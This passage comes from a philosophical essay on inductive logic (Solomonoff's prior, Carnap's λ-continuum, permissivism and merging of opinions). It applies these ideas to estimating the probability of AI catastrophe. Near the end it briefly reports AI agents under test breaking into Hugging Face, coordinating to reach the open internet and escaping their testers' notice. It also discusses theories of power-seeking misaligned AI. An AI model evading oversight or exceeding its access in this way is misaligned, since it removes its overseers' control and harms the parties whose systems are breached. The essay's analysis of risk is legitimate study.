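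One might still hope that the prior is the best anyone can do. Reichenbach had tried to justify induction by arguing that it will succeed if any method does. We could treat the semi-computable functions as all the possible methods of prediction. The Solomonoff prior is one of them, and its total error on any sequence exceeds that of any other by at most a fixed amount. This claim has an advantage over the learning condition because it assumes nothing about the world, while the learning condition concerns only worlds with computable patterns. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, does not share the computational limits of statisticians.

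Sterkenburg argues that the hope fails because a method of prediction consists of the ratios, not the priors behind them. The universal prior's ratios are not semi-computable, so it is not among the methods with semi-computable predictions. If we admit every method whose estimates eventually settle, the prior's predictions do qualify, but a diagonal argument shows that no method in this larger group is as good as all the others. The same problem arises at every higher level of incomputability. His 2018 paper concludes that "Putnam's argument stands".

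In a later chapter, *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) asks what the programs contribute if we give up computability anyway. A much simpler function also learns every computable pattern. There are only countably many computable probability functions, so we can give each a positive weight and take the average. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, this average obeys the probability axioms. It is not computable, because no program can list all the computable probability functions. Sterkenburg finds the assumption behind it, that some computable process generates the data, more natural than the corresponding assumption for Solomonoff's prior.

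### The choice of machine

The prior also depends on the universal machine, because a program's length depends on which operations the machine treats as basic. On another machine, the program for "ten 0s and then 1s" might have 5 bits and the program for "0 for ever" 12. After ten 0s, the probability of another 0 would then be 1/129, or about 0.008, compared with 0.99 on the first machine. Neth calls such machines "gruesome" because they bring back Goodman's problem.

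The usual defence is that different machines can simulate one another. Any program for machine A will run on machine B if we put a translator in front of it, a piece of code that makes B simulate A. Suppose the translators in both directions take 10 bits each. Every program for A then has a counterpart for B that is at most 10 bits longer, with at least 2^(−10), or 1/1024, of its weight. The same holds in reverse, so the probabilities that the two versions of the prior give to the same data differ by a factor of at most 1,024.

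Predictions can differ even more. The odds between 0 and 1 as the next symbol depend on two priors, each of which can differ by a factor of 1,024, so the odds can differ by a factor of up to about a million. One version could put the odds at a thousand to one in favour of a 0, and the other at a thousand to one against. 10 bits is also very small for a translator. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes many thousands of bits, and the theory sets no upper limit. We can make any finite sequence come out as simple by choosing a machine that has a short program for it.

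In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg finds no principled way to pick out the most natural machine, and compares the choice with Carnap's choice of λ. The comparison is close because both choices amount to choosing a prior. For λ, the prior is over the unknown chance. For the machine, Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that the choice is equivalent to choosing semi-computable weights for a list of hypotheses that contains all the semi-computable functions.

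Solomonoff changed his mind much as Carnap did. He wrote in 2009 that for a long time he had regarded the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as "a serious flaw in the concept" and had looked for an objective choice. In his later work he accepted the choice as a subjective element and used it to include prior information.

Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's prior succeeds because it assumes that the pattern is computable and gives every computable pattern some weight. Its preference for short programs affects only how soon it learns which pattern is the true one. The arithmetic in the 20-bit example used only the fact that the true pattern had a positive weight. If we gave a long program a weight of 1/4 and a short one a weight of 1/1000, the function would still learn either pattern, and it would learn the long program's pattern faster. The prior's success therefore does not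 support the appeal to Occam's razor made by some writers, who argue that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's prior prefers simple sequences and provably learns every computable pattern.

### Agreement in the long run

Defenders of the prior reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. If two machines have 10-bit translators, each version of the prior gives every sequence at least 1/1024 of the probability that the other does, so any event with positive probability under one has positive probability under the other. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that each version gives probability 1 to their predictions converging. In the example of the ten 0s, one more 0 refutes the program that the gruesome machine favoured. Since "0 for ever" takes 12 bits on that machine, its version of the prior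 can give the next 0 a probability of 1/2 or less at most 12 times.

This agreement has two limits. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper stated without qualification that different versions converge. His 2026 chapter points out that for each pair of versions there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although each version gives probability zero to such a sequence occurring. The order of the choices also matters. If we fix two machines and then collect data, their versions will almost certainly converge. If we fix the data first, however much there is, we can still choose a machine whose version predicts something quite different next. Scientists are in the second situation, because they always have a particular finite body of evidence.

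Neth accepts for the sake of argument that agreement in the long run would make the prior objective enough, but he objects that no one who uses the prior in practice can rely on that agreement. Defenders usually answer the charge of incomputability separately, by saying that we can use a computable approximation. One can limit the search to programs below a certain length and stop each after a certain number of steps. As these limits rise, the results approach the true prior, which Solomonoff described as a "gold standard" for systems of induction. Neth argues that the defence based on long-run agreement and the defence based on approximation cannot both be right.

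A usable approximation must be a computable probability function, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to its own infinite diagonal sequence as a whole. Another approximation, with a different diagonal sequence, may give the first one's a positive probability. In that case the theorem about agreement no longer applies, because one function gives zero probability to a sequence that the other treats as possible.

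Two simple computable functions can disagree more as they share more evidence. One is c†, whose diagonal sequence is G, G, G and so on. The other gives a weight of 1/2 to "all are G" and a weight of 1/2 to c†. After ten Gs, the second function gives the next G a probability of 0.9995, while c† still gives it 1/2. With more Gs, the second function becomes practically certain that all individuals are G, while c† continues to give that law a probability of zero. The second function gave this outcome a probability of 1/2 from the start, so its user cannot dismiss it as improbable. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one function gives a positive probability to something that another excludes, it also gives a positive probability to their disagreement growing towards its maximum as they share more evidence.

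According to Sterkenburg's chapter, any computable method of prediction, including c†, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior if we choose a suitable universal machine and set of limits. We can choose them so that the only program within the limits is the one for that method. A defender of the prior would have to say which approximations are acceptable, and could require them all to agree about what is possible. Neth replies that they would then all exclude some of the same computable patterns in advance, although the prior was supposed to make no assumption beyond computability.

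Neth therefore presents a dilemma. People who rely on approximations can no longer say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. People who rely on long-run agreement have to accept that the prior is essentially incomputable and so cannot guide scientists or artificial agents. One of his referees suggested avoiding the dilemma by saying that a person's degrees of belief are those of the true prior and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts this is possible, since a person or a physical machine can apparently represent and act on only a computable prior.

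Sterkenburg points out another weakness in the referee's suggestion. To use the prior, we have to stop calculating at some point and make a prediction. If a program could decide when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and will miss some pattern. If no program could, it is hard to see how we could use the prior at all. Either way, Carnap's investor, who has to decide this week, would be acting on some computable function.

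Sterkenburg argued in March 2026 that there can be no universal method of prediction. The Solomonoff prior comes close to meeting both of Putnam's conditions, but if they are requirements, coming close is not enough. He also doubts that the prior is useful as an ideal. No approximation keeps its one special property, that it learns every computable pattern, and the theory provides no way to judge which approximations are better in the short run. Advice to approximate the prior amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

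Sterkenburg applies this to recent attempts to explain why large neural networks predict unseen cases well. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that certain networks, before any training, favour functions that a common compression program can describe briefly, and they suggested a connection with Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may well be important, but as evidence about one particular set of assumptions, which will suit some kinds of data and not others. He thinks researchers would do better to find out which kinds those are than to treat the networks as steps towards a universal prior.

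Neth points out that none of this should trouble a subjectivist such as Savage, who accepted that honest people who communicate freely may still disagree. But it is a problem for anyone who wants a single prior that makes no substantive assumptions about the world.

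## Whether the lack of one function lets rational people differ

Savage could accept lasting disagreement between honest people because he thought that rationality allows more than one set of degrees of belief. Philosophers now call this view permissivism. Its opponents defend the uniqueness thesis, that for any body of evidence and any proposition, exactly one degree of belief is rational. Carnap's failure to find a single confirmation function seems to support permissivism.

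(1) If evidence fixed one rational degree of belief in every proposition, exactly one initial confirmation function would be correct.

(2) No formal requirement that anyone has found so far picks out one function.

(3) If no formal requirement picks out one function, no single function is correct.

It would follow that two people can have the same evidence, disagree about how probable something is, and both be rational.

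### From one degree of belief to one function

If every pair of a hypothesis and a body of evidence had one correct number, those numbers would make up a function, so premise (1) looks true by definition. But a confirmation function must also obey the probability axioms, so the numbers for different bodies of evidence have to be consistent with one another.

Suppose that Adams, Brown or Clark committed a burglary alone. Suppose also that evidence clearing Clark makes Adams twice as probable as Brown, evidence clearing Adams makes Brown twice as probable as Clark, and evidence clearing Brown makes Clark twice as probable as Adams. Three detectives, each with one of these pieces of evidence, would each have consistent degrees of belief of 2/3 and 1/3. But no single initial function yields all three results, because it would have to make Adams twice as probable as Brown, four times as probable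 as Clark and eight times as probable as himself. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) treats such cases in general. Even if any two people agree whenever they conditionalize on an event that both think possible, there may be no initial function from which the whole group's degrees of belief can be derived.

A defender of premise (1) can answer with a betting argument. Someone who accepted all three rules would regard each of these bets as fair:

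- win 1 if Adams did it, lose 2 if Brown did, and call the bet off if Clark did;
- win 1 if Brown did it, lose 2 if Clark did, and call the bet off if Adams did;
- win 1 if Clark did it, lose 2 if Adams did, and call the bet off if Brown did.

Whoever the burglar is, the person wins 1 on one bet and loses 2 on another, a net loss of 1. So premise (1) holds for anyone who accepts the betting argument for the probability axioms, as Carnap did.

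The uniqueness thesis comes in several strengths, which Titelbaum and Kopec distinguish in *Plausible Permissivism*. Evidence might support a hypothesis to exactly one degree, say 0.7, without requiring everyone to believe it to that degree. People cannot work out such numbers to many decimal places, so someone who believes it to degree 0.68 might still count as rational. After nine black balls out of ten, λ = 1 gives a probability of 0.86 that the next ball is black, and λ = 2 gives 0.83. A defender of uniqueness could treat this difference as imprecision about one correct value, but could hardly say the same about 0.86 and 0.70.

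### What the requirements leave open

Premise (2) needs a small correction, because some formal requirements do pick out one function. Equal weights for state-descriptions give c†, and equal weights for structure-descriptions give c*. However, nobody has found a requirement that picks out one function and that a rational person would be wrong to reject. Symmetry has a better claim to being rationally required than either equal-weight rule, but infinitely many functions satisfy it.

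Several decades of failure do not prove that nobody will find a single confirmation function. Titelbaum's theorem is a better guide to future attempts than Carnap's record, because it shows that any requirement that lets us learn from experience must favour some predicates over others. A successful attempt would therefore have to include a reason for preferring "green" to "grue", and that reason is unlikely to be purely formal.

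### Correctness without a formula

Premise (3) is the weakest of the three. Gödel proved that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, but few mathematicians conclude that the sentences a program leaves out are neither true nor false. Similarly, there might be one correct confirmation function that nobody can define. Timothy Williamson assumes an initial probability function that measures the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses before investigation, but he does not assume that anyone can define it by the form of sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says little more about it. His view therefore allows for a single correct function but gives two people who disagree no way to find out who is right.

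The comparison with arithmetic supports the possibility of an undefinable function. But mathematicians agree on a great many arithmetical truths, which gives them reason to think that the unproved ones are of the same sort. Outside deduction and games of chance, however, there are few numerical degrees of confirmation on which everyone agrees. If logic does not make one function correct, we need to know what else could.

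Subjectivists hold that each rational person has an initial function, and that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to it. If the evidence entails the hypothesis, the initial function makes no difference. Otherwise, it can determine whether the evidence counts for or against the hypothesis. For example, a red first ball counts for a red second ball on the "fast" function and against it on the "contrary" function. Titelbaum and Kopec accept that for most pairs of evidence and hypothesis, there is no fact about support until someone specifies a standard such as an initial function.

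One objection is that this seems to permit absurd opinions. In 1956 the philosopher Patrick Suppes gave the example of a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and found them green or ripe but never rotten. Suppes thought it unreasonable for the man to give rotten grapes a probability of 2/3 next time, although nothing in Savage's axioms forbids it. Carnap's conditions rule this out if green, ripe and rotten start with equal probabilities. The probability of rotten grapes is then 0.02 with λ = 1 and 0.13 with λ = 10, and no value of λ takes it above 1/3. But Suppes added that he was not prepared to say which distribution was best, and Carnap's conditions do not determine this either. The example therefore counts against the most liberal subjectivism but does not support uniqueness, since many functions remain after the absurd ones are rejected.

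Matthew Kopec thinks the correct function may depend on a person's aims. Carnap's calculations of error suggest how this could work. For ten draws of two kinds of ball, λ ≈ 3.2 minimizes the largest possible average error, while λ = 2 minimizes the error averaged over all possible shares of the two kinds, treated as equally probable. After nine black balls out of ten, people with these two aims would estimate the share of black at 0.80 and 0.83. Neither has overlooked any evidence, and neither aim is obviously wrong.

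Other subjectivists doubt that anyone's total evidence is definite enough to fix a probability. QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that treats probabilities as an agent's personal degrees of belief. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) argues that no agent ever has a complete body of evidence, so every assignment of probabilities involves a leap of faith. This is a reply to the view that people differ only because their backgrounds differ, and that only one assignment is right once we hold fixed everything an agent knows, sees and remembers. If the reply is right, the uniqueness thesis could still be true of complete bodies of evidence, but it would apply to nobody. Carnap's investor would have to act on a partial statement of what he knew.

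### White's case for uniqueness

Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, gave the best-known arguments for uniqueness in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). One of them concerns new evidence, and Carnap's formula can illustrate it. Ann uses λ = 1, Ben uses λ = 10, and both have seen nine black balls out of ten. Ann's probability that the next ball is black is 0.86, and Ben's is 0.70. The next 24 balls are all black. Ben's probability rises to 0.86, exactly what Ann's was before those draws, and Ann's should rise to 0.96.

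White asks why Ann should not stay at 0.86. If permissivism is true, 0.86 was a rational degree of belief for her before, and it is rational for Ben now, on the same evidence she has. So it seems that she may ignore 24 black balls.

Subjectivists reply that Ann may not switch standards whenever she likes. Her function already gave another black ball a probability of 0.96, conditional on these 24 being black. Titelbaum and Kopec therefore distinguish the claim that the evidence requires a single degree of belief of each person, given that person's standards, from the stronger claim that it requires the same degree of belief of everybody. White's argument supports only the first claim, but White later made clear that he meant the second.

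This reply works only if Ann's earlier standards bind her later. The philosophers Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden have asked why they should bind her if the evidence does not require them. Titelbaum and Kopec admit that the traditional arguments for consistency over time have well-known flaws. Carnap's 1952 position is more vulnerable to this objection than subjectivism is, because he allowed people to change their inductive method as they would change a saw. Ann could therefore keep her opinion by changing λ from 1 to 10. Carnap might have answered that wanting to keep an opinion is a bad reason for changing methods, but then he would have to explain why some reasons for choosing λ are better than others.

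White's other argument concerns where standards come from. Suppose that MIT teaches its students standards on which the evidence supports a certain claim, while Berkeley teaches standards on which the same evidence supports its denial. A prospective student has all the evidence but can't tell which way it points. If both sets of standards are rational, she can choose her future opinion by choosing a university, even if she chooses it for the weather. She might as well toss a coin and adopt the opinion now. White finds this absurd, and thinks that she would be no better off after graduating if she still saw her standards as the result of such a choice. The case has some basis in real life, since the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a similar account of how people of his generation came to accept or reject the analytic–synthetic distinction, depending on whether they had studied at Oxford or Harvard.

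Titelbaum and Kopec think that White has misdescribed what permissivists must say. They imagine two students at different universities, neither of whom knows what the other's university teaches, and a third student who knows what both teach. The third student has more evidence than the others, so permissivists can call the other two rational without having to let her pick an opinion by tossing a coin.

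Uniqueness would not help the prospective student much either. Suppose λ = 2 is the only rational value but nobody can show this, and one university teaches λ = 2 while the other teaches λ = 10. She is still in the position White describes, because she cannot tell which standards to trust, and students who learn the right ones do so by luck. White's argument would be a strong reason to prefer uniqueness if there were also a way to find the right function, but Carnap could not provide one.

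Richard Feldman, who named the uniqueness thesis, wrote that once people have discussed their starting points openly, each needs a reason to prefer one over the other. Permissivists can cite reasons other than evidence, such as a person's aims, or deny that a starting point needs a reason. Ann could say that λ = 1 learns quickly, and Ben that λ = 10 is less easily misled by a lucky run. Both statements are true and explain the choices, but neither shows that the other person made a mistake.

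White also defended principles of indifference in 2010. Such a principle would be the natural source of a single confirmation function, since an indifference principle over structures gave c*. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that both this defence and the 2005 arguments fail.

### How much disagreement to allow

Permissivists usually argue from examples in which two opinions both seem reasonable. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that permissivists have no general account of why the evidence allows several opinions in one case and not in another, or of how many it allows.

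Carnap's theory determines how far rational people can differ. Deduction fixes some probabilities, and symmetry fixes others, such as the probability that a particular ball is black when we know that three of the four are. The rest can vary only as far as the admissible values of λ and γ allow. If two people agree on γ and each uses some λ between 1 and 2, the range Carnap finally favoured, their probabilities for the next individual can never differ by more than 1/6. If γ is 1/2, they differ by at most about 0.03 after nine black balls out of ten.

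This answers the objection only if we can explain the limits of the range. Explaining why λ may be 2 but not 4 is the same sort of problem that defeated attempts to justify a single value. The most liberal subjectivists avoid it by allowing every function that satisfies the probability axioms, but they must then allow the contrary function too. The objection is therefore most serious for moderate permissivists, who include most people attracted to Carnap's later work.

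Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a related problem about the limits of rational opinion. Suppose we think the rational values of λ run from about 1 to about 2, but are unsure exactly where the range ends. Someone who uses 1.5 can be confident of being inside it, while someone who uses 1 or 2 may be just outside. The middle value then seems better, so permissivism appears to allow opinions that we have reason to abandon. Carnap, however, recommended 1 and 2 because they are whole numbers. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, replies that the objection depends on whether we should be certain about the rationality of our own degrees of belief, and that permissivists can plausibly resist it. Even if the objection succeeded, it would lead people to agree on λ only if they already agreed on the range.

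### Probabilities without exact values

Perhaps the evidence does fix one rational attitude, but not a precise number. Maher allows that many ordinary probabilities lack a numerical value, and he cites Keynes's argument that some cannot even be compared. In Carnap's terms, we could represent a vague probability by the values that a range of confirmation functions gives.

Suppose we admit every λ from 1 to 10. Nine of the ten balls drawn from one urn were black, as were forty of the fifty drawn from another. The probability that the next ball is black runs from 0.70 to 0.86 for the first urn and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the second. Black is more probable from the first urn with λ = 1 and from the second with λ = 10. If the range is all that the evidence supports, black is neither more probable from one urn than from the other nor equally probable from both. This is the sort of case Keynes had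 in mind when he denied that all probabilities can be compared.

A defender of uniqueness can accept this and say that everyone with this evidence should have the same vague opinion. But if someone offers us a prize for drawing a black ball from whichever urn we choose, we have to choose one, and the range does not determine which. Two people with the same vague opinion may reasonably choose differently. Uniqueness would then exclude disagreement in belief but not in action, and Carnap wanted inductive logic to guide action.

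The width of the range also matters. If we admit every positive λ, then whenever nine tenths of the balls drawn have been black, the probability that the next ball is black ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, whether we have seen ten balls or ten million. A person whose opinion is this whole range would hardly learn anything from a larger sample. Setting an upper limit on λ solves this problem, but then we have to justify the limit.

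### Facts instead of rules

The philosopher of science John Norton denies that we should look for a universal rule. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all do. The inferences have the same form, but the first is reliable enough for chemistry textbooks to depend on, and the second is weak. The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

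One could try to repair the rule by restricting it to things that are uniform in the relevant respect. Norton thinks we cannot define "uniform" here without mentioning facts about bismuth and wax, unless it just means "suitable for this kind of inference". He concludes that particular facts justify inductions, each within its own domain, and sums this up as "All induction is local." He treats simplicity the same way. Scientists fit exponential curves to growth and sine curves to cycles because of what they believe about those processes, even though a polynomial might fit as well and look simpler.

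Suppose that, in Carnap's formula, a given melting point has an initial probability of 1/100, and that all three samples tested have had it. With λ = 2, the probability that the next sample has it is 0.60 for both bismuth and wax, though a chemist would use a λ close to 0 for bismuth and a much larger one for wax. Carnap would reply, as with dice, that λ = 2 is for someone without the chemist's knowledge. Norton rejects the idea of such a starting point and calls a prior formed before any evidence "mythical".

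According to Norton's theory, one inference is better than another because of a fact about the domain, not because of logic or a person's standards, and this holds whether or not the scientist knows the fact. This undermines premise (3), since an induction can be correct without a formal rule. But the theory does not support uniqueness as philosophers usually state it, because the same evidence could support different conclusions in a world where elements were not uniform. It also conflicts with Carnap's view that statements of confirmation are analytic.

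Facts cannot settle a disagreement while nobody knows them. Norton observes that, before the rise of modern chemistry, it was quite hard to know which properties would be the same in all samples of a substance. Two chemists of that time could have had the same evidence and different expectations, and neither could have appealed to the fact that would have shown who was right. Scientists also learned by induction that elements are uniform, so on Norton's theory earlier facts must have licensed that induction, and still earlier facts must have licensed the inductions behind those. He argues that this does not bring back Hume's problem of justifying induction. Even if he is right, the facts rarely supply exact probabilities, and they do so mainly where there is a known chance process, such as a coin toss. They make it "most likely" that the next sample of bismuth will melt at 271 °C, without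 giving a number.

### Agreement as evidence accumulates

Permissivists often respond to worries about disagreement by saying that shared evidence will remove it. The following table gives the probability that the next ball will be black if nine tenths of those observed have been.

| Balls observed | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Difference between λ = 1 and λ = 10 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.504 |
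| 100 | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.032 | 0.536 |
| 1,000 | 0.8996 | 0.896 | 0.0036 | 0.70 |

The probabilities given by λ = 1 and λ = 10 differ by less than 0.01 after about 350 balls, but someone with λ = 1,000 still assigns a probability of 0.70 after a thousand.

The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, on which defenders of universal priors rely, covers such convergence in general. QuantEcon's online lecture for economists, *Merging of Opinions*, states it clearly. Let P and Q be two people's probability functions for an endless sequence of observations, and suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Then Q gives probability 1 to the two people's opinions merging as they observe the same data, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the whole future shrinks to zero. If P also gives probability zero to every event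 to which Q does, then P also gives probability 1 to merging. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition more simply as agreement on which events are possible.

All functions in Carnap's continuum with a positive, finite λ satisfy the condition with respect to one another. But c† does not satisfy it with respect to any of them, because c† gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly 1/2, and they all give that frequency probability 0.

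The condition holds in only one direction between Haldane's prior, which gives the law that all balls are black a probability of 1/2, and c*, which gives it zero. After a thousand black balls, people using these two priors agree closely about the next ball, since both give it a probability above 0.998 of being black. But they disagree about the law, because the probability that every future ball will be black is 0.999 on Haldane's prior and still zero under c*. At the start, the user of c* was certain that their opinions would merge, while the user of Haldane's prior gave this a probability of only 1/2. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

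Real disagreements often violate the condition. For example, a forecaster who judges days exchangeable gives probability zero to an endless pattern of wet spells, while one who expects spells does not. On the usual Bayesian reading, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out, the theorem also concerns only what the people themselves should expect, not what will actually happen.

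The theorem explains how scientists come to agree, which critics of subjectivism thought subjectivism could not do. According to Savage, his opponents held that science must rest on criteria "on which all reasonable men agree". If people start with different but compatible functions, they will come to agree closely wherever they share enough data, as scientists often do. Where there is little data, we should expect them to differ, and they do. But Titelbaum and Kopec point out that demanding that people with the same total evidence agree without consulting one another restates the uniqueness thesis.

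The theorem does not specify how long agreement will take, and for an unprecedented event, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, there may be no long sequence of similar cases to observe.

Even people with moderate values of λ may have to act while they still disagree. Suppose an investment gains 25 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, and nine of ten similar investments have succeeded. Ann, with λ = 1, estimates a gain of about 8 and invests, while Ben, with λ = 10, estimates a loss of 12.5 and does not. If they had seen 900 successes in 1,000 cases, both would estimate a gain of about 12 and invest.

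## What follows for the probability of AI catastrophe

Ann and Ben could learn from ten similar investments, but nobody has a record of cases similar to a catastrophe caused by AI. Governments and companies still have to decide now how much to spend on preventing one. That decision would be easier if people who pooled all their evidence about AI and made no mistakes in reasoning had to reach the same probability of catastrophe.

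The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to support this hope. If two rational people start with the same prior, and each knows the other's current probabilities, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their probabilities must be equal. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on risky projects that any member of a group could start alone, grants that this "sounds like good news" but calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. If Carnap's project had succeeded, it would have supplied that assumption, because logic would have given everyone the same initial probability function. Without identical priors, people can share all their evidence and still assign different probabilities.

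Some writers on AI have tried to calculate a single figure anyway. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. He warned that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say the risk is more likely than not below 3%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that we have no access to an "objective" probability of doom, though it recommends experts' estimates as a guide for policy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

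### A toy calculation

This example is invented, and its results are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose everyone agrees that companies have put ten new AI systems to work (s = 10) and that none has caused a catastrophe. Carnap's formula then gives a probability of λγ/(10 + λ) that the next system will cause one, where γ is the probability before any trial.

| Kinds of outcome | γ for catastrophe | λ | The next system causes a catastrophe | At least one of the next ten does |
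|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1/2 | 1 | 4.5% | 29% |
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1/2 | 2 | 8.3% | 48% |
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1/2 | 10 | 25% | 90% |
| Catastrophe, lesser harm, no harm | 1/3 | 2 | 5.6% | 35% |

Four people with the same data give four different probabilities that the next system will cause a catastrophe, and the highest is more than five times the lowest. The first three differ only in λ. The fourth uses the same λ as the second but also has a word for lesser harms, which lowers the starting probability of catastrophe from 1/2 to 1/3.

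A starting value of 1/2 is hard to defend for a catastrophe. With λ = 2, someone who starts at 1/2 has a probability of 1 in 12 after the ten safe trials, while someone who starts at 1/1000 has 1 in 6,000. The first probability is still 500 times the second because, as long as no catastrophe has happened, the formula multiplies each starting value γ by the same factor, λ/(s + λ). Further safe trials shrink the difference between the two probabilities towards zero, which is all that the theorem about merging opinions guarantees, but they leave the ratio unchanged. For a rare and enormous loss, the ratio matters more than the difference.

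### What Carnap's languages leave out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, OpenAI's researchers did not know this was happening, and hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet. Many people found the incident alarming, but in the toy case it counts as an eleventh trial without a catastrophe, so with λ = 2 the probability of catastrophe falls from 8.3% to 7.7%.

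Adding "near miss" to the list of outcomes doesn't help, because under the λ-condition a near miss lowers the probability of catastrophe exactly as much as an uneventful trial does. People were worried partly because the agents cooperated with each other and escaped their testers' notice, and the continuum leaves out relations like these.

Much of the concern about AI also rests on theories, such as the theory that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek power even if nobody asked it to. The continuum cannot represent such a theory, since the only evidence it uses is how many individuals were of each kind. We could give the theory a starting weight, as with the theories in Putnam's example, but somebody would have to choose it.

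Carnap would probably have answered, as he could about dice, that our background knowledge belongs in the evidence e. This is manageable for dice, but for AI it would mean writing down what we know of computer science, economics and the history of technology in a formal language, which nobody has done.

The systems people fear most also do not exist yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few for a good trend line. A trend line would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future technology people worry about. De Morgan's rule for unforeseen species has the same limit. It gives a probability that the next animal will be of a new species, but not that the new species will be dangerous.

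### Twelve reviews of one argument

Real estimates of AI risk come from people's judgement, so how much they vary is an empirical question. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, wrote a report that divides the danger into six premises. Each premise has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all are true by 2070. The foundation asked outside readers to review a draft. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is one reviewer's completed form. The instructions on the form were to read the report and answer a set of questions, and short answers were fine.

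*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of these reviews, including some added later. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment added forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table compares a few of the answers, in percent.

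| Premise | Carlsmith | Eli Lifland | Leopold Aschenbrenner | David Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced, planning AI systems becomes feasible by 2070 | 65 | 65 | 25 | 75 | 80 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40 | 75 | 40 | 0.1 | 58 |
| Some systems seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage | 65 | 90 | 65 | 30 | 25 |
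| This leads to the disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 95 | 50 | 98 | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 1 |

Thorstad's overall figure is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, although he thought the first premise more probable than Carlsmith did. Most of the gap comes from the third premise, where they differ by a factor of 400, and the fifth, where they differ by a factor of 80. All the reviewers had read the same report, but they also brought a great deal of other knowledge, so the spread in their estimates may reflect differences in their evidence.

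The table also shows that some of the disagreement concerns values. Aschenbrenner gave the last premise only 50% because he thought systems that humans failed to correct might have goals that are only slightly misaligned, and perhaps better than human goals. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the forecasters on that premise because he saw it as largely a matter of philosophy or ethics.

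He did not move far towards their overall figure of 1% either. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much their record on short-term questions counted for long-term ones, and his own estimate already took into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, though. He also suspected that how much weight people give to considerations matters more than which ones they have in mind, and that weight is harder to argue about. Carnap's λ and γ are weights of this sort in a much simpler setting.

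In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022), Lifland objected to the division into premises itself. He argued that asking how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe may push everyone towards low estimates, and that one could instead ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose someone tends to answer "80%" to any plausible claim. If catastrophe requires six such claims to be true, they will give it a probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. If safety requires six such claims, they will give safety 26% and catastrophe 74%. Consistent probabilities would not depend on the division, but people who estimate one step at a time may not be consistent.

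### The adversarial collaboration

The Carlsmith reviewers mostly worked separately. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether prolonged discussion would bring people's views closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, all specialists in the subject. For eight weeks they read background material, discussed it online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

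At the start, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that whatever change they made did not come from the arguments. The fact that the gap hardly narrowed is more informative than its size, which shows nothing about AI researchers in general because the institute chose the groups for their disagreement.

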